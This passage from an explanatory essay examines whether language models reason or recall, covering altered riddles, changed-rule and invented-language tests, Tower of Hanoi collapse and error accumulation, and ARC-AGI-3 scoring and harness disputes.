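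The results still limit how much exact copies can explain, because having the answer online is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to solve a puzzle. Even if memory explains all of GPT-6.1 Sol's drop, the model solved two thirds of the puzzles that people posted after its cutoff. It also missed nearly a quarter of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier, whose answers had been on a public website for years.

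All nine models attempted 193 of the puzzles without a technical error, and all nine failed on 17 of those. Only three of the 17 were riddles, though riddles made up 75 of the 193. Mathematics was the most common label among the 17, and several of the others hid a message in a story or in the layout of the text. One of the unsolved riddles describes something that is "gone before you know it" yet goes on and on. The accepted answer is pi, with a pun on pie, but the two best models answered time. Time also seems like a good answer, so at least one of the 17 failures has more to do with the riddle than with the models' ability.

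A new puzzle can still follow an old template. One puzzle in the set is a "Riley riddle", a form popular on the site, in which the lines give clues to the beginning, middle and end of a word. Only GPT-6.1 Sol found the answer, "infinite", whose ending sounds like "night" and so fits the clue "quite unlit". A model trained on hundreds of Riley riddles would already have learned how to break up the word in a new one.

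### Changing the details

A variation test changes a puzzle's details to see whether a model can still solve it. The best-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues presented in 2025. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A child who knows how to share out apples can still do it when the number of apples or their owner changes. They tested 25 models, which did consistently worse on the new versions, and concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

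Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) argue in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that this conclusion went too far. They retested 20 of the models with statistics that allow for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant change in accuracy in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. When the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model did no worse on the new versions once it could write a short program to do its calculations. Only two models had results that the researchers could not explain except by reliance on patterns from training.

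A consistent drop across 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easier numbers, every model would score lower on the new versions. On the other hand, a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the retest covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Either way, GSM-Symbolic provides little evidence about current models.

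Even a change that leaves a puzzle's logic and numbers alone can be hard to interpret. In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) shuffled the clues in about 140 puzzles on family relationships, and one model's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. When they inserted an irrelevant sentence instead, its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The drop amounts to only nine or ten answers, so it may be partly noise.

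A better variation makes the remembered answer wrong without making the puzzle harder. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy comes into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday. The listener has to explain how. Three days after Friday is Monday, so "Friday" can't mean the day both times. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name.

Now suppose that the cowboy rides out on Monday. Monday is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to explain. Changing this one word makes the question easier, but a model that recognises the riddle and recalls its answer will still say that the horse is named Friday.

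The altered version is much more informative than the original. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model that reasons would get either version right 90% of the time, while a model that relies on recall would get the original right 95% of the time and the altered version 20% of the time. If someone starts out 20% sure that the model reasons, a correct answer to the original lowers that probability to 19%, while a correct answer to the altered version raises it to 53%.

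In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs and gave each question ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if the trick were still there.

The researchers also tested for memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. If a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is about as clear a sign of recall as a behavioural test can give, because harder arithmetic or confusing instructions would not produce opposite effects on the two versions.

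Still, the models did more than recite. The change of wording made a considerable difference, since they looked for a trick in 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time overall. The test also ran every model without the mode that writes out long reasoning first, and it asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. A model that can check its first idea may well do better. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) did ask for step-by-step reasoning, on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Models from 2024 and early 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones. Better prompts for reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

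Some collections of altered puzzles exaggerate how often models fail on them. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed its puzzle writers to make a small edit to a famous puzzle, check that large models got it wrong, and try again if they didn't. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but because it leaves out edits that the models handled correctly, a low score on such a collection doesn't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

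### Changing the rules

A model could pass a variation test by remembering a method and applying it to new details. Changed-rule tasks, which researchers often call counterfactual tasks, are meant to make the familiar method fail. Lewis and Mitchell's analogies with a shuffled alphabet are an early example. More recently, *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) rewrites 472 mathematics problems under rules such as "Addition happens before Multiplication". Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, whereas the usual rule, which the model saw in training, gives 14.

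*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that on a test like this, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that the models recited familiar rules instead of reasoning from the new ones.

The drop alone doesn't establish that. Webb's objection to the shuffled alphabet applies here too, since a new rule may require extra steps that a model does badly for unrelated reasons. The wrong answers are more informative than the score, because a model that answers 14 has gone back to the usual rule, while one that answers 21 has probably followed the new rule and made a mistake. It would also help to include new rules that don't conflict with familiar ones, such as the meaning of an invented symbol. If the model handles those well and fails only when it has to override a familiar rule, extra difficulty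 is a poor explanation for the drop.

These steep drops come from very small models. The closest test of recent ones is *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four others to trace the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. The questions were long and open-ended, so a model could just as easily have answered poorly because it missed a consequence as because it fell back on familiar facts. The results therefore don't show whether the newest models can follow a simple rule that contradicts what they have read.

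### Inventing a language

An invented language goes further because it can change the symbols and the rules together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used invented languages to test the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that only stitch together superficial patterns in text. The researchers described each language's rules in ordinary English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each task 50 times on each of five model set-ups, including GPT-4o.

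One task controls for simple copying. Models wrote a story after reading a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. In one version, the instructions said to write ordinary English anyway, and in the other they said the pairs were the building blocks of a new language. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first version and 57% in the second. Both versions included the same list, so the instructions about how to use it must have mattered.

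The translation tasks were much harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, and the other tense endings also change places, so a model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. Another task combined about 17 rules and used digits and punctuation in place of letters, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical answer from Qwen, a Chinese model, scored 0.65 when it could write out its reasoning first. GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and two other models scored zero.

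The main comparison was with a random string of characters. Beating that is not very impressive, because a model could do it with a few correct fragments. But Qwen sometimes produced the whole answer exactly, which neither luck nor memorization can plausibly explain. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and their solutions, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

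This is good evidence for Zimmerman and colleagues' limited claim that some models can follow the meaning of an instruction when familiar patterns of text suggest a different response. A few clear successes are enough to support that claim, but not to show that models do this reliably, and the models in the study are fairly old. The method also doesn't rule out templates altogether. Training text contains many grammars and descriptions of invented languages, so a model may well have learned a general way to apply a described rule. That seems more like an ability than a shortcut, but these tasks test only ability with language.

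Zimmerman and colleagues also use their approach to criticise ordinary benchmarks. In most questions, the answer that makes sense is also the one that familiar wording would suggest, so you can't tell from a correct response how the model got there. The egg puzzle has this problem, because putting the nail on top is both good engineering and the sort of thing people would write.

### When is reuse a kind of reasoning?

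A common reply is that people reuse templates too. A doctor recognises a pattern of symptoms, and a student solves a new equation with a method from last week's lesson. We don't usually say that they failed to reason.

Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults, who made the opposite mistake from the models. The adults got 80.5% of the altered riddles right but only 50.5% of the originals, which they often missed because they took the words too literally. So people have a default too, and the researchers mention that children overuse a newly learned strategy until they find out when it works.

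But the comparison doesn't show that people are better at resisting a memorised answer. The researchers left out responses from people who already knew a riddle, so most of those counted apparently had no memorised answer to resist. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle well might also answer "the horse is called Friday" automatically. In a fair test, people would learn the original riddles and then, a few weeks later, answer the altered versions under mild time pressure.

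The reply is therefore right that reuse doesn't disqualify an answer. As Zimmerman and colleagues point out, almost anything a model does counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. The test is whether the content of the problem controls which patterns the model uses and how it combines them. The answer should change when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. Reciting the horse's name fails this test, but counting three days from Friday passes it, even though the model learned to count from other people's text.

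It also matters how widely a model can reuse a method. If the method works only for one kind of story problem, it is closer to a trick than to what most people mean by reasoning, which would also handle new combinations of rules in an unfamiliar language. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and the same model can reason on some tasks and rely on tricks for others. One could test this with the egg puzzle by replacing the laptop with a sheet of newspaper. A model that only remembers the shape of the answer would still lay the newspaper across the eggs and stand the bottle on top.

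## What do failures on long puzzles show?

A person who has worked out how to solve a small version of a puzzle can usually solve a bigger one, given enough time and paper. Researchers can therefore keep a puzzle's rules the same and add pieces to check whether a model has learned a general method. The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which studied large reasoning models. These are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

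### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver has to move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

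In the other three puzzles, the number of moves needed grows more slowly. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

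Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

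On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model solved none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle did not help.

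Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had no generalisable reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity, and suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers. They also acknowledged that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning. Critics of the models were less careful. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that these critics took the puzzle paper, which was covered in The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal, as conclusive evidence that the models do not really reason and are mere stochastic parrots.

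### Which replies hold?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. (He credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One of his objections is that the token limit was too low for the longer solutions. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

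But most of the models had already collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen concedes. He suggests that they cut their answers short, and quotes one that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That surely happened sometimes, but an answer cut short would be an unfinished list of correct moves, and the simulator usually found a mistake within the first 100 or so moves of the ten-disk puzzle.

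Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got around the limit by repeatedly giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so the limit can't be the whole explanation, though the exact point is uncertain because they made only ten attempts at each size. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most of these failures, the models made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without making progress.

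The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues originally marked the models wrong for not finding one. Their revised version drops these cases. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs need only 11 moves, and the objection doesn't affect this finding. But the finding may not apply to every reasoning model of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, but it struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three.

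Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved crossings with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The solution is simple despite the puzzle's size, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Nobody ever leaves their own agent, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is over, after 197 crossings. Size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen says much the same about the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines every move. That probably helps explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in that puzzle but went wrong at about the fourth move of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect instead that the model failed because large river crossings are rare online. But crossings with 100 pairs must be rarer still, and Gemini solved them, so the regular pattern seems to matter more than familiarity with the puzzle.

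In his last experiment, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models had probably seen such programs in training, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

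The programs show that the models knew the method, though not that they could have worked it out themselves, so ignorance of the method can't be why they failed. As one would then expect, a written procedure didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with Checker Jumping, but there the procedure was a general search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, which is much harder to follow by hand than a fixed series of steps.

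### How small errors add up

Someone can know a method and still make a mistake when carrying it out a thousand times. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent. Its chance of making L moves in a row without a mistake is then 0.999ᴸ. The table shows this chance for the Tower of Hanoi, both for this model and for a less accurate one.

| Disks | Moves | Flawless run at 99.9% per move | Flawless run at 99% per move |
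|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of a flawless run, because the solver has to move the smaller stack twice. At 15 disks, even the more careful model has only about six chances in a quadrillion of a flawless run. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at choosing a move than it was with five disks. A model with a sound method and an occasional slip would almost certainly fail at 15 disks, and so would a model with no method. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the failure is almost no evidence about reasoning.

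Some of Apple's results fit this calculation well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. A constant error rate of about 0.67% per move would give 18.2% at eight disks and only about 3% at nine, which could easily produce no successes in 25 attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit a constant error rate less well. Its first mistake in the ten-disk puzzle often came at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should have solved the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time, but it was nearly perfect. With 12 disks, its first mistake came before move 50, though a constant error rate would put it at about the same point as with ten. The model's error rate per move apparently rose as the puzzle grew.

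Shojaee and colleagues offer another argument against error accumulation. They reran R1 with the randomness in its choice of words switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed. This shows that random word choice wasn't the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it. With the randomness off, R1 should also give nearly the same answer every time, so repeated runs at each size of the Tower of Hanoi amount to about one attempt.

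Failures on short puzzles are harder to explain as small errors adding up. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete an 11-move river crossing 99% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that three properties of a puzzle limit what a model can learn to solve: how the solution grows, how many actions are possible, and how local the effects of each move are. In River Crossing, every trip changes who is with whom on both banks, and a trip that breaks no rule can still make no progress toward a solution.

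Whether a slip at move 600 counts against a model's competence, or only against its performance on that attempt, depends on how competence is defined. If competence means knowing the method, the slip hardly counts. But many definitions reasonably include reliable execution, since a bookkeeper who understands double entry but gets every long ledger wrong is not good at bookkeeping. A good bookkeeper also checks the work. If the more careful model in the table noticed and fixed 99% of its slips, its chance of solving the 15-disk puzzle would rise from almost nothing to 72%.

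### Newer models and step-by-step checking

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine families of puzzles. These included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. They tested six reasoning models at five or more levels of difficulty and defined the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. The average threshold across all the puzzles was between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate the longest as difficulty rose, and about 80% of its answers were correct overall.

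The researchers expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually and a model that matches patterns to fail abruptly, so they read the abrupt failures as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their paper also contains the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts an abrupt drop even for a solver with the right method. We therefore can't use the sharpness of the drop to distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. Some of the collapses may also have occurred because the model ran out of tokens, since the researchers did not raise the token limit for harder puzzles and counted an unfinished answer as a collapse.

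The differences between puzzles are more informative. GPT-5 Pro solved the satisfiability problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but it failed early on several other puzzles. Utsho and colleagues credit it with exceptional resilience in such spatial problems. But they list the scramble as the input for this puzzle, and anyone who has it can solve the cube by undoing the moves in reverse order, without picturing the cube.

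*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 grid puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku. Each puzzle has one solution, and hobbyists rarely post solutions online, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. A program can check the board after every move and report which rule the solver has broken and where. The number of moves in a solution explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The compressibility of the move list, which measures how repetitive it is, explained about 39%. This agrees with the contrast between the 100-pair crossing and the 11-move one, in that models find a long repetitive solution easier than a short one that needs a new decision at each step.

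When they had to give the whole solution at once, the best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved about 27% of the puzzles. That figure somewhat understates GPT-5.2's ability, because at its highest reasoning setting 35% of requests failed after one to four hours without returning an answer. About 42% of the answers it did return were correct, though the missing ones may have involved harder puzzles. With reasoning switched off, it solved only one puzzle in 300. More reasoning clearly helped here, so the decline that Shojaee and colleagues saw looks less like a fixed limit.

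Waugh also let models move step by step, consult the checker and correct themselves. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving none of a set of 30 puzzles to solving nine. With extended reasoning, its success rate rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.3%. The checker helped by identifying rule violations, but a board that breaks no rules can still be a dead end, so the models had to find the solution themselves. Many of the single-answer failures must therefore have come from mistakes that the models could fix once the checker pointed them out.

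These results come from single runs, and the step-by-step samples are small. Waugh also has no results for people, so we can't tell whether 27% is poor by human standards. The best model on Sudoku solved a third of the puzzles, and 49% of the puzzles in the full set were not solved by any model, but models released before late 2024 solved almost none. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so current models can probably reach at least 56%.

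## Do puzzles built to be unfamiliar measure general intelligence?

Language models are trained on text that explains the rules and common strategies of old puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, which helps them even with a new Sudoku grid. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to remove this advantage. Each task has its own rule, which the solver has to discover from a few examples or by experiment. A good score should therefore depend on how efficiently the solver learns something new, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

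Three versions of the test have appeared since 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs them. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), each new version addresses limitations that progress on the previous one revealed.

### Grids with a hidden rule

In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, cell by cell. In one public task from version 1, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and in the second grid some of the black cells have turned yellow. After comparing a few pairs, most people see that yellow fills every area the green lines completely enclose, while any area with a gap in its border stays black.

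Finding this rule requires some notion of inside and outside, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet tried to design tasks that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects and space that people seem to have from very early in life. This is supposed to make the comparison between people and machines fair.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the published list of permitted knowledge omits logical operations such as AND and NOT, which several tasks need. The paper also objects that every task has a single correct answer and requires the solver to find the simplest rule that fits the examples, a structure that few problems outside puzzles share.

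Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines more steps in each task. A task might include a small legend that assigns a colour to each number of holes. The solver has to work out what the legend means, count the holes in every shape, and recolour each shape to match. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a version 2 task, compared with 30 seconds for version 1.

### Games without instructions

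Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games wait for each move, so slow thinkers are not at a disadvantage.

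In a public game code-named ls20, the player sees a map with walls, a small block, a symbol in the corner of the screen, and another symbol in a frame on the map. After a few key presses, the player learns that four keys move the block and that every move shrinks a bar. When the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. If the block touches a certain tile, the symbol in the corner rotates. The block can enter the frame only when the two symbols match, and entering it completes the level. Later levels add complications, such as tiles that change the symbol's colour.

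Pressing keys at random wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts. The designers accept this because the first level is a tutorial. For later levels, their usual limit was one random win in 10,000 attempts. They also rejected games that relied on scaling up a single idea, as the Tower of Hanoi does when disks are added.

To check that the games differed from one another, they looked for a single program that could solve two of them. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The test is sensible for that purpose, but it can't measure how much the games resemble whatever a developer used for training.

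The foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps another 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so the developers could in principle see the games. The other 55 are for a competition with tighter security. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

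### What "humans can solve 100%" means

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions beforehand and earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that each game was solved by some people. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's published logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is quite plausible given the rule for choosing games. It is hard to reconcile with Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably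 score above 90%.

### Scoring by actions

Version 3 measures how many actions a player needs to complete each level. The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number that a middling person took, counting only the people who completed that level. An unfinished level scores zero. The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. The score for a whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

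Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and gets the following results (the numbers are invented).

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | did not finish | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | did not finish | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 168.75, and dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a score of about 11%. The agent completed three levels out of five, which would sound much better. Even an agent that finished every level would score only 25% if it took twice as many actions as the human baseline. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but its formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. The limit on the score for a whole game stops this from mattering much.)

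The squaring is meant to penalise brute force. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition learned to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as much as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, so a program can reach a low double-digit score without understanding much of a game's rules. A high score is much harder to explain this way, because a program that stumbles on the solution will use far more actions than a person.

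ARC Prize describes action efficiency as the rate at which a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. This fits part of Chollet's definition, since each action is a piece of experience and a better learner needs less of it. But the score leaves out another part of the definition, which is what the player knew beforehand. Two agents that finish a level in 20 actions get the same mark even if one of them has practised on a million similar games.

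The score also leaves out the cost of thinking, and by cost per game, people are still more efficient than GPT-6 Astra. The model's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers got through about nine games per session, so ARC Prize paid them less than $21 per game, even with the bonus.

### From near zero to 99.9%

Scores on the first two versions rose slowly and then very quickly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden version 1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), but scored only 3.0% on version 2 in May 2025. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions, according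 to Alberto.

Scores on version 3 also rose sharply within about six months. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that matched the human baseline on the tutorial level of each five-level game and completed no other levels would have scored 6.7%, so the model was failing, not just playing slowly. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored much higher in September.

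ARC Prize has revised the launch scores. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. The human baseline was then the second-best of the ten players, and an AI got no extra credit for beating it. By late April, ARC Prize had adopted the more lenient rules above, and Opus 4.6 had moved into first place. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so the easier baseline probably wasn't the only change. Both sets of scores show that the models of March 2026 could barely play, but the ranking means very little when scores are this close to zero.

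ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games, together with the models' reasoning, to explain why the earlier models did so badly. One common failure was to understand the immediate effect of an action but misunderstand the game as a whole. In ls20, for example, a player might notice that a tile rotates the symbol without realising that the symbol has to match the one in the frame.

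### What GPT-6 Astra did

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model write notes and choose which ones to keep throughout a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of play becomes too long, the adapter condenses it so that the model can reuse earlier work. Both harnesses can run the model at several levels of reasoning effort before it acts.

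| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning clearly helped with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it also saved money because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

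The headline score of 99.9% was the highest of several runs. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft announcement, which journalists saw before the launch, gave 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% as the score at maximum effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the setting with the best result. This is the same selection effect as in the egg puzzle, but it is very small here because every setting in the table scored at least 98.4%. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's report has 62.7%.

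After the launch, many reports made a more misleading comparison. They set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. TNW, which had made this mistake itself, says the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. On those figures, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On average it took 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Random play or exhaustive search can't plausibly explain this. A player who solves a game in fewer actions than most people, with no instructions, must have worked out quite a lot about how the game works, unless it already knew something very similar.

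Astra's notes support this. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. For ls20, such a note might read "tile turns symbol; frame opens if symbols match". These notes are better evidence than most explanations a model gives of its own behaviour, which can be invented after the fact. With the Standard harness, the model has to rely on its notes once it can no longer see the earlier part of the game, so if the rules in them were wrong, it would usually play badly.

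### Does the harness belong to the system?

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. It argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that people walk into the test centre and solve games without tools or advice, so a generally intelligent machine should manage without special help. To show that a score can come entirely from the harness, ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

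In a less extreme example, researchers at Duke University wrote a harness that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. With it, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize took these results as evidence that engineered harnesses don't transfer to unfamiliar games. The 0% without the harness on the first game also understated Opus 4.6's ability, since the model could read the screen and choose moves well enough to win with it.

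In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official harness was understating its models' ability too. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, although the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 screens. Some levels take a person 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model reached the end. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old record instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

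The memory that OpenAI's two settings provide can reasonably count as part of the system, like the notebook described earlier. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody would call that outside help. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products, and they contain no information about the games, unlike a harness that replays human moves.

The lower score is still useful for comparing models because the Standard harness treats them all alike. Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW says that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be partly right. Anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but another company would have to build its own version for its own models.

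Astra's lower score also reveals a weakness. The Standard harness let it keep notes, and a person with a bad memory and a good notebook might do very well at these games, but Astra apparently did not always write down what it would need. This could matter in long projects, where any system eventually has to decide what to remember. But OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so a test that removes that reasoning may understate their ability.

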